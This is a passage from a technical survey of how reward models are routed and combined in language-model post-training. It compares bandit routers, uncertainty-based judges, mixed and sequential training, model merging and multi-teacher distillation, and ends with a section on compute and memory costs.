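LinUCB is a standard algorithm for this problem. It predicts each arm's payout as a linear function of the context c, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the arm with the highest total:

$$c^\top \hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}, \qquad \hat\theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k$$

After arm k yields a bandit reward ρ in context c, the algorithm adds ccᵀ to A_k and ρc to b_k. The matrix A_k records the contexts in which the arm has been chosen, so the bonus shrinks for familiar contexts.

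Suppose every prompt is a maths problem, so that c is the number 1, and α is 1. For each model, A starts at 1 and b at 0. Model P has labelled nine batches with an average bandit reward of 0.6, and model Q has labelled one batch with a bandit reward of 0.5. P's predicted reward is 5.4/10 = 0.54 and its bonus is 0.32, for a total of 0.86. Q's predicted reward is 0.5/2 = 0.25, but its bonus is 0.71, for a total of 0.96, so LinUCB chooses Q. If Q's bandit reward stays at 0.5, LinUCB chooses it three times in a row and then returns to P.

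Thompson sampling accounts for uncertainty through random draws instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true payout, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. With the same history, P's distribution has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.32, and Q's has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so Thompson sampling picks Q about 35% of the time.

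### LASeR: one reward model per batch

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses LinUCB, a contextual bandit algorithm, to choose reward models during DPO training. For each batch of 16 prompts, LinUCB picks one of four reward models, each with about 7 billion parameters, based on the average of the policy's representations of the prompts. The policy generates 30 responses per prompt, the chosen model ranks them, and the policy trains on ten of the resulting pairs. The bandit's reward is the negative of the training loss on that batch, rescaled to between 0 and 1 using the range of past losses.

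The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B on three reasoning benchmarks.

| Use of the four reward models | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 80.41 | 69.43 | 65.66 | 71.83 |
| Average of all four scores | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| Random model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Model ranked highest on RewardBench | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
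| Best single model in hindsight | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
| Pairs on which the models agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |

LASeR beat the averaged scores by 2.67 points and the best single model by 1.19. The averaged scores are a weak baseline because each reward model's score is the log-probability it assigns to the response, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is sensitive to differences in scale between models. Selecting pairs by agreement avoids this problem, and LASeR beat that method by only 0.91 points. Over five repeated runs, LASeR clearly beat agreement on StrategyQA and GSM8K, but its lead on MMLU was smaller than the variation between runs.

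These gains probably don't come from matching reward models to prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the context, and it averaged 76.39, slightly above LinUCB. This makes sense, because the average of 16 shuffled problems from one benchmark looks much like the average of any other 16. Some of the benefit may come from using a variety of reward models. Choosing a reward model at random for each batch did better than the average result of training on one throughout (73.62), although the random runs also lasted 25 rounds instead of 10.

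The evidence for matching is better on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. LASeR chose the Qwen reward model for about half of the maths prompts, but used it less than the OLMo and Eurus models for creative writing, which fits the three models' strengths on RewardBench. The resulting policy won 56% of comparisons against a policy trained on the top-ranked reward model, and 73% against one trained on averaged scores. However, Nguyen and colleagues had already sorted these prompts into five categories and filled each batch from a single category, so LASeR only had to learn which model suited which category.

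### BayesianRouter: one reward model per pair

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu list three weaknesses in LASeR. Prompts in one batch may need different reward models, LinUCB often settles on one model after a few batches, and the bandit starts with no knowledge of the models. Their method, BayesianRouter, chooses a model for each pair of responses, uses Thompson sampling, and starts from what a second router learned offline.

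The offline router learns from 50,402 preference pairs with known answers. Wu and Lu first ran all four reward models on these pairs and recorded which were right on each. A small language model encodes the prompt with each response, giving two lists of numbers, e and e′. A further layer turns their sum and absolute difference into one embedding h, so h doesn't depend on the order of the responses. Each reward model n has its own list of numbers, E_n, and the product of h and E_n is the model's predicted ability on that pair. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, but compares reward models instead of responses. When one model was right about a pair and another was wrong, the router is trained to predict higher ability for the first. An auxiliary task, predicting whether each model is right, lets the router also learn from pairs on which the models agree.

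During policy training, the router keeps a normal distribution over a weight vector for each reward model, with mean μ_n and covariance Σ_n. The initial mean is E_n and the initial variance is 0.02. In each batch, the policy writes six responses to each of 16 prompts, and four pairs per prompt go to the router. A simplified example with a one-dimensional embedding, h = 1, shows what happens to one pair:

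1. Two reward models have means of 0.60 and 0.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.14. The router draws 0.55 for the first and 0.62 for the second, so it picks the second.
2. The second model decides which response is better, and that label enters the policy's DPO training.
3. The DPO loss on this pair is 0.60, while the average for the batch is 0.69, so the raw payout is 0.09. If the 20th and 80th percentiles of past payouts are −0.11 and 0.14, the rescaled payout is 0.8.
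4. The router updates only the model it used. With the noise variance set to 1, the new variance is 1/(50 + 1) = 0.0196 and the new mean is (50 × 0.50 + 0.8)/51 = 0.506.

With a real embedding, the last step is

$$\Sigma_n' = \Big(\Sigma_n^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_n' = \Sigma_n'\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \hat r_i h_i\Big)$$

where the sums run over the pairs in the batch that went to model n. In the example, the offline knowledge counts for as much as 50 new pairs.

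This combination looks fragile in one respect, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between ability scores, while the payouts always lie between 0 and 1. If the offline scores were around 3, even a perfect payout of 1 would lower the estimate for the model the router had just used.

Wu and Lu trained a Llama 3 model with online DPO, using four reward models of 0.6 to about 7 billion parameters. In the table, the first three columns are win rates against the policy before DPO, and the last two are accuracies. The first row shows the result from whichever of the four reward models did best on each benchmark.

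| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Random model | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Online router only | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| Offline router only | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
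| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

BayesianRouter came first on all five benchmarks, but its leads over the best single reward model are small. Its 1.4-point lead on AlpacaEval-2 is about 11 of 805 prompts, and its 2.5-point lead on MT-Bench is two of 80. That baseline is demanding, though, because a developer would not know in advance which single model was best.

LASeR did worse here than a majority vote on every benchmark, and worse than the best single model. Its advantage in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments therefore did not carry over to another team's setup. The online router alone also did worse than the best single model on all five benchmarks, so BayesianRouter seems to depend heavily on its offline training.

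### The training loss as a signal

Both bandits score a reward model by the policy's training loss on that reward model's labels. A low loss means the policy fits the labels easily, but the labels may still be wrong.

The DPO loss on a pair depends on how far the policy has already moved towards the response labelled as better. In BayesianRouter's setup, suppose training has raised the odds of response A over response B by a factor of e, about 2.7. A label that favours A then costs 0.31, and a label that favours B costs 1.31. If B is really the better response, the reward model that corrects the policy gets a low payout, and the one that confirms its mistake gets a high one. (Before any training, the loss is 0.69 whatever the label, so it contains no information about the reward model.)

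Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss shows that a reward model gives informative and consistent rankings. They add that a policy can usually tell good responses from bad ones to some extent after supervised fine-tuning, so a reward model's agreement with the policy is weak evidence that its rankings are right. This argument is reasonable for random errors, which are hard to fit. When they added random noise to the reward scores, LASeR lost only about a third as much accuracy as taking the models in turn. But a reward model that always scores the longer response higher is perfectly consistent, and a policy can easily learn to rank responses the same way. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the bandit might wrongly favour a reward model built on the same language model as the policy.

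Replacing the training loss with a payout based on whether the preferred answer was actually correct and the rejected one wrong lowered average accuracy from 76.32% to 73.87%. The drop seems to reflect a problem with this particular payout more than a strength of the loss. The payout is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, so it often can't distinguish between reward models, and it did worse than taking the models in turn (74.95%).

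Wu and Lu tested the signal more directly by replaying 2,939 pairs with known answers from RewardBench 2. Choosing a reward model at random gave the right label 84.48% of the time. The online router without offline knowledge reached 85.68%, well below the 87.65% of the best single model. Adding online learning to the offline router raised its accuracy from 87.92% to 88.23%, a gain of about nine pairs.

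Part of the weakness comes from comparing each pair with the rest of the batch, because a hard pair produces a high loss whichever model labels it. Wu and Lu tried comparing the loss under the chosen model's label with the average loss under all four models' labels for the same pair. This raised the online router's accuracy to 87.72%, which only matched the best single model, and it requires running every reward model, which routing is meant to avoid.

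### Unfamiliar data

The offline router doesn't have this problem because it learns from known answers, but it has to generalise to new kinds of prompts. On held-out pairs from one of its training datasets, it picked a reward model that gave the right label 90.31% of the time, against 81.43% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, which was not in its training data, its lead shrank to eight pairs (87.92% against 87.65%). Both tests left out pairs that all four models got wrong, so a perfect router would have scored 100%.

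| RewardBench 2 category | GRM, 3 billion | Skywork, 0.6 billion | Random choice | Offline router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.33 | 77.64 | 79.94 | 84.85 |
| Precise instructions | 68.44 | 70.92 | 65.96 | 65.60 |
| Maths | 81.18 | 90.05 | 82.80 | 86.83 |
| Safety | 96.00 | 92.70 | 92.80 | 96.20 |
| Focus | 95.73 | 92.38 | 87.80 | 92.07 |
| All | 87.65 | 85.34 | 84.48 | 87.92 |

On precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, the router did worse than either of these models and slightly worse than random choice. A simple rule that sent maths and precise instructions to the Skywork model and everything else to the GRM model would have done better overall. It would have labelled 89.0% of the pairs correctly, based on category sizes inferred from the percentages. This rule was chosen with the results already known, but a developer could find a similar one by testing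 each reward model on a few hundred labelled pairs per category.

Wu and Lu suggest that the available preference data may be too small or too narrow for the router to generalise well. A larger encoder helped only a little, raising accuracy to 88.06%.

### What the bandit experiments leave out

All the reward models in these two pools estimate overall quality, so the experiments compare routing with other ways of using an ensemble. Neither study compares a router with a tuned weighted sum of different objectives, such as helpfulness and safety.

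The training loss would be a poor way to choose between objectives such as helpfulness and safety. If a policy has begun to comply with requests for bomb-making instructions, a helpfulness model's labels would match its behaviour better than a safety model's, giving a lower loss. The bandit would then get a higher reward for using the helpfulness model on prompts where it should use the safety model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASeR doesn't consider trade-offs between safety and task performance.

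Both studies also trained their policies with DPO or similar losses on labelled pairs. Wu and Lu expect that BayesianRouter could help PPO but did not test it. DPO uses only which response was preferred, so differences in scale between reward models don't matter. PPO and GRPO also use the size of the score, so a router that sent different responses to the same prompt to different reward models would bring back the problem of comparing their scores.

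### Routing by uncertainty

A router can also use a reward model that takes little compute for most pairs and call a stronger judge when that model's uncertainty is high. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this with a model that compares two responses directly. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary level, which makes uncertainty about a single score hard to interpret, and comparing pairs avoids this problem. The model outputs a preference strength and an uncertainty value u that grows as a pair looks less like the training data. If u exceeds a threshold, the language model DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

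They deliberately ignore uncertainty that arises because people disagree, since a stronger judge can't do much about that. To train the policy, they give each response an advantage equal to its average lead over the other responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \tilde p(x, y_i, y_j)$$

Here K is the number of responses, and p̃ comes from either the lightweight model or DeepSeek-R1. This lets policy-gradient methods use routing by pair. DeepSeek-R1 returns only a win, a loss or a tie, so the developer still has to set the scale by deciding how large a lead a win represents.

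On RM-Bench, a set of comparisons designed to expose stylistic biases, the reward model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-R1 on 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 81.9%, against 77.1% for sending the same number chosen at random. The effect on trained policies was smaller. With about 18% of pairs routed by uncertainty, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% for no routing. Xu, Lu and colleagues did not train a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it's unclear how much improvement was possible.

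The choice of uncertainty measure matters a good deal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies a language-model judge that helps choose the best of several responses, where only a quarter of the cases can be checked more carefully. Checking the cases where the top scores were close captured only 5% of the possible gain. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score, and checking the cases with the widest intervals, captured 26%. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models on both their accuracy and the calibration of their stated uncertainty.

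Developers can also use the uncertainty without a second judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) builds it into GRPO, on the grounds that standardising scores within a group can amplify the least trustworthy scores.

*RLAR* uses a language model as the router. The router reads the prompt, the responses and descriptions of the available reward models, then picks a reward model. If none fits, it downloads another or writes a program to check the answer. On 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1's choices led to the right response 90.4% of the time, against 87.2% for the best single reward model and 78.4% for random choice. In policy training with GPT-5 as the router, the average over nine benchmarks was 41.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 47.2 for Qwen3-8B. These averages were 1.8 and 1.3 points higher than when GPT-5 scored every response itself, and 8.2 and 2.8 points higher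 than with the hand-made assignment. Some of the lead over the hand-made assignment may come from better checks, because *RLAR*'s programs included extra tests. The router also relies on developers' descriptions of their own reward models, so an exaggerated description could lead it to send prompts to a reward model that judges them badly.

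## Training one model on all categories

Giving each category its own reward model keeps the scores apart, but every category still trains the same network. CGPO merges the categories' gradients (the directions in which each would change the parameters) into one update:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t \sum_{l} \rho_l\, g_l(w_t)$$

Here w stands for the model's parameters, α for the step size and g_l for the gradient of category l. The developer sets the task weights ρ_l in advance. Xu and colleagues' method has one such weight per category, although they object that weighted sums of rewards need careful tuning, often by intuition.

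Most recipes have no explicit ρ. They mix prompts from all categories in one batch, and each category's share of the prompts acts as its weight. If 60% of the prompts are maths problems, maths has a weight of 0.6. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) writes the resulting objective as a sum over domains, each with its own verifier and sampling weight. In CGPO, by contrast, each g_l is an average over its category's prompts, so adding prompts makes that gradient less noisy without giving it more weight.

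### Two gradients that conflict

Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 1) for chat prompts and (−1, 1) for harmful prompts. For a small step, a category's reward changes by roughly the step size times the dot product of its gradient with the update. The dot product of the two gradients is −2, so a step along either one alone lowers the other category's reward. Weighting the chat gradient by ρ and the harmful-prompt gradient by 1 − ρ gives the merged update (4ρ − 1, 1).

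| Weight on chat | Merged update | Change in chat reward | Change in safety reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| 0.50 | (1, 1) | +4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | (2, 1) | +7 | −1 |

The changes are in multiples of the step size. No response gets a score from both reward models, but the developer still faces a trade-off much like the one in a weighted sum. Both categories improve only if ρ is between 1/6 and 1/2.

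Equal weights favour chat partly because its gradient is more than twice as long. If the developer first scales both gradients to length one, equal weights give changes of +0.87 and +0.39.

Real gradients differ in length by more than this. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025), Wu, Samanta and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, sampling every task equally often. On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared length of the coding gradient was up to 15 times that of the maths gradient, although coding improved less than most of the other tasks. In a second mixture of tasks, the squared length of the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder maths, and the arithmetic gradient still dominated after most of the improvement in arithmetic was over.

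GRPO had already standardised the rewards, so putting them on a common scale does not remove the gradient imbalance between tasks. Neither the size of the advantages nor the length of the responses explained the imbalance. When Wu, Samanta and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, the average score fell in five of six comparisons, so a large gradient is a poor reason to train more on a task. They leave methods for evening out the gradients to future work, and it is unclear how much the imbalance lowers accuracy.

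### When the categories stay separate

If a policy were a lookup table with a separate entry for each prompt, training on one category would not change its behaviour on the others. The task weights would affect how fast each category improved but not its final performance. A neural network behaves almost this way if the categories share no prompts, the network has enough capacity for all the behaviours, and it can tell from the prompt which behaviour to use. Xu and colleagues accept that a large enough model could reach the best result on both safe and unsafe prompts.

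The last condition is hardest to meet for prompts near a boundary between categories. A question about killing a computer process looks a little like a dangerous request, so training the model to refuse requests for help building a bomb may also make it refuse this question, even if only the helpfulness reward model scores it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that changed a model's responses to prompts it was never applied to. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt switched on, and OpenAI trained it with a separate reward. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training these mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

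The model had still learned to distinguish the two conditions. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Some of that difference comes from the system prompt, which asked for playful language. The habit also spread through training data, as well as through shared parameters. OpenAI found goblins in model-written responses it had reused for supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4. Goblins are harmless, but a reward for user engagement could presumably spread flattery in the same way.

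Training on one category can also improve performance on others. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on open-ended prompts with a learned reward model greatly improved reasoning and coding, while training on problems with checkable answers helped conversation much less.

### All categories in each batch

The simplest approach is to train one model on every category at once. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares this with training five specialists, in maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, and then combining them. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base. The combined model in the table was distilled from the five specialists, using a method described below.

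| Benchmark | Before RL | Specialist in that domain | Specialists combined | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 48.0 | – | 61.6 | 61.2 |

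Mixed training nearly matched the combined specialists with 58.3% of the GPU hours, and it beat the maths specialist at maths. Performance clearly dropped only in coding. Training in one domain mostly helped performance in the others. For example, training on instruction following alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0 to 67.8. However, mixed training severely weakened the model's ability to check the steps of its own solutions.

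All five domains used rewards that a program can verify, so this is weak evidence about helpfulness and safety, where the rewards can favour opposite behaviour. Results also vary between mixtures of reasoning tasks. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained on four domains together did worse than the versions trained on one domain each, and the gap varied greatly by domain. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) reports that mixed training slightly improved results on two puzzle tasks but worsened an existing loss on a telecom task.

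With mixed training, developers can combine rewards separately for each category, by a sum or a gate, as long as differences in scale between categories don't distort the update. They still have to choose the task weights or batch shares. In *To Mix or To Merge*, dataset sizes determined the shares, with maths making up about 25% of the prompts and tool use about 12%. The balance also depends on whether shares are measured in prompts or tokens. *KARL* (2026), which trains a search agent on two tasks, balances them by number of tokens. If a loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, and half the responses are 8,000-token proofs and half are 500-token chats, the proofs get 94% of the weight.

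### One category after another

Training on one category at a time keeps rewards from different categories out of the same batch. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters first on human preferences, then on instruction following, maths, coding and software engineering. The table tracks an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning.

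| After | ArenaHard (chat) | IFEval (instructions) | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Human preferences | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Coding and software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

The preference stage contained no coding problems but raised the coding score by more than ten points, probably because it made the model less wordy and repetitive. It also lowered the score for following exact instructions by 20.7 points. Wang, Lee and colleagues expect forgetting when two stages reward conflicting behaviour on similar prompts. Both conditions applied here, since the preference prompts resembled those in IFEval and the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that can conflict with strict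 formatting rules.

The next stage could have undone the gains in chat, because a rule that checks word counts gives full marks to a badly written summary of the right length. To prevent this, the developers trained this model to follow instructions only in the mode without written reasoning. Its IFEval score in the other mode still reached 85.3, which is another example of a reward affecting behaviour outside the setting where it was applied. Models that always reason were trained with a gated reward instead. A response scored 0 if it broke any instruction, and 1 plus a preference score between 0 and 1 if it followed them all. Developers who train in sequence may therefore still have to combine rewards, because a later stage may need a second reward to preserve what the model learned in an earlier one.

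The later stages did little damage in that project. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) found more damage in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, where they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on coding, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The maths score rose from 59.6 to 66.5 during the maths stage, fell to 59.9 after question answering and ended at 57.7, below where it was before the maths stage.

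The two-parameter example would not have predicted this. In a separate run that mixed all four domains, the gradients for maths and question answering were almost perpendicular, so a small step for one should barely have affected the other. But a whole stage of training moves the parameters a long way, by an amount δ, and the change in the maths loss is then approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

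where g is the gradient of the maths loss and H measures its curvature. At the end of the maths stage g is close to zero, so the second term can dominate. It is large if δ points in a direction in which the maths loss curves steeply. Ding and colleagues found that the curvature along a direction selected from the later changes was four to seven times that along comparable random directions. Maths and question answering also relied on many of the same neurons, while creative writing had less in common with either.

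A short second round of maths training brought the score back to 66.0 with limited changes elsewhere. It also gave the best average of all the methods compared, including mixed training.

Developers who train in sequence don't need to put the rewards of different stages on a common scale, and can choose the learning rate and response length for each stage. They choose the order and length of the stages instead of weights. There seems to be no generally correct order. Wang, Lee and colleagues got much worse results when they put instruction following before human preferences, but *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses that order. With its newer reward model, preference training hardly affected instruction following, so it made sense to put instruction following first, as the more damaging stage, and repair the harm afterwards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also mixes three compatible domains in one stage,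 which again requires choosing their shares by hand (55% science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output).

### Averaging separately trained copies

Developers can also train a separate copy of the model for each reward or category and combine the copies afterwards. An early version for language models was rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023. All the copies start from the same parameters w₀, each one trains on a single reward, and the final model is a weighted average of their parameters:

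$$w = w_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - w_0), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The λᵢ act as reward weights, but the developer chooses them after training and can try many settings without retraining. The rewards don't need a common scale, although a reward that moves its copy further has more influence on the average. The method relies on the copies staying close enough that parameters between them also work well, which is not guaranteed.

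Plain averaging also dilutes each copy's training, because with three specialists and equal weights, the final model keeps a third of each one's change. In *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), averaging specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering closed 33% of the gap between the starting model and the specialists. Task arithmetic, which lets the λᵢ add up to more than one, closed 86%. In *To Mix or To Merge*, averaging five specialists gave a mean score of 53.7, while five more elaborate merging methods gave between 60.2 and 61.0, close to mixed training.

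*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds no significant difference between merged and jointly trained models on AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps. But every trained model completed only 12% to 16% of the tasks, so a modest difference may have gone undetected.

### Distilling specialists into one model

Many recent recipes combine specialists through further training. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a fresh model (the student) writes a response, a router picks the specialist for that category (the teacher), and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. The advantage of token t is

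$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO applies one score to the whole response.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column averages the share of the gap closed in each of the three domains.

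| Method | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Mixed training | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Training in sequence | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Imitating the specialists' responses | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| On-policy distillation | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

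Distillation did best overall, but its lead over mixed training was modest. It solved only eight more of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and mixed training did better on two benchmarks not shown here, AIME 2025 and IFEval. Sequential training did worst because the maths stage, the second of three, closed only 57% of its gap, and maths scores then fell during the third stage. Given Ding and colleagues' result, repeating the maths stage might have helped.

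Other comparisons are less favourable to distillation. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that it scored only 0.4 points higher than mixed training. In *KARL*, the two methods performed similarly on the two training tasks, but mixed training generalised better to other tasks. However, *KARL*'s distilled model learned by imitating the specialists' responses, not from its own. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned imitation matched on-policy distillation and merging the weights recovered most of the gains.

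Large developers have adopted distillation anyway. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 distilled domain experts into one general model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V3.2 also had a mixed reinforcement learning stage, which V4 replaces entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) with twelve, including one for safety and one for human preference. One attraction is that teams can train specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one of them.

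*Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses distillation midway through training to restore abilities that earlier stages had weakened. Distillation raised the model's score on hard ArenaHard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while ordinary preference training reached 80.7 after 160 steps. The comparison favours distillation because the teacher had already been through preference training.

Each specialist can use whatever combination of rewards suits its category. *DeepSeek-V4*, for instance, trains specialists with different length penalties and turns them into separate modes for short and long reasoning, so it doesn't need a single weight for brevity. The distillation stage needs no rewards, and *Motif 3* turns its verifiers off. But the developer still chooses how many prompts each teacher gets. *DeepSeek-V4* also gives each teacher a weight, typically based on the teacher's relative importance.

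These weights are closely related to reward weights. Suppose each specialist πᵢ is the best possible policy for a reward rᵢ under a KL penalty with coefficient βᵢ, so that πᵢ is proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ/βᵢ). Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] + \text{constant}$$

Matching the specialist is therefore the same goal as maximising its reward under the same penalty. Mixed training and distillation would lead to the same policy on each prompt, given enough capacity and training, and differ mainly in how much feedback the student gets along the way. If several specialists teach the same prompt, with weights cᵢ that add up to one, the best student is

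$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{c_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i \frac{c_i}{\beta_i}\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

which is the solution for a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights cᵢ/βᵢ. A specialist trained with a weaker KL penalty counts for more. Real specialists stop short of the optimum, and some recipes use no KL penalty, so the match is only approximate. Sending each prompt to a single teacher avoids the sum, but a prompt that belongs in two categories, like the question about two medicines, would still require either a teacher trained on both qualities or a weight for each of two teachers.

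## Compute and labour costs

Using several reward models takes more GPU memory and more time to score responses during a training run. Developers also spend time and compute outside the run on finding weights, training routers and maintaining categories.

### Scoring passes and total time

Suppose a step uses 1,024 prompts with eight responses each, which makes 8,192 responses. A weighted sum of four separate reward models takes 32,768 scoring passes, because every model scores every response. If each prompt goes to only one reward model, the step takes 8,192 passes, which is 75% fewer.

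The saving in total time is smaller, because scoring a response is much quicker than writing one. The policy needs a pass through its network for every token it writes, while a reward model reads the whole response in a single pass. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 68.4% of training time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model when responses could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured lower shares, 49% on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

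Let G be the time a step spends on everything except scoring, and s the time one reward model takes to score all the responses. If four models run one after another, the step takes G + 4s. With one model per prompt it takes about G + s, so routing saves this share of the time:

$$\frac{3s}{G+4s}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical times for a model with 70 billion parameters: 30 to 45 seconds for generation, 5 to 8 for scoring and 12 to 21 for the rest. With the middle of each range, G is 54 seconds and s is 6.5. Four reward models would then make the step last 80 seconds and routing would cut it to 60.5, a saving of 24%. These are rules of thumb, but *RELACE* (2026) measured a similar ratio, with 49.16 seconds for generation and 6.85 for a pass over the finished text. (That pass assigned credit to an agent's actions, but the computation is of the same kind.)

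Long reasoning shrinks the saving further. If generation takes 95% of a step with one reward model, scoring takes at most 5%, and replacing four reward models with one saves at most 13%.

Developers can also run the reward models in parallel on separate GPUs. Scoring then takes only as long as the slowest model, so routing saves less time but more hardware than it does when the models run one after another. Some of the scoring could run on GPUs that would otherwise be idle. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish its responses sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

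### Why routed models still take up memory

At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 GB, and four of them occupy 56 GB. A batch of mixed prompts will probably need all four, so they must either stay in GPU memory or be loaded in turn. According to *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026), mainstream training frameworks run every stage on one shared pool of GPUs, so reward models compete with the policy for memory.

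If the developer sorts the responses by reward model, each model needs loading only once per step, while working through the prompts in their original order could take hundreds of swaps. But a weighted sum also needs each model loaded only once per step, so routing saves no loading unless a whole batch uses the same model. This is one reason LASeR chooses a model for each batch of 16 prompts instead of for each prompt. Training on one category at a time saves loading in the same way.

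### Measured times for LASeR and BayesianRouter

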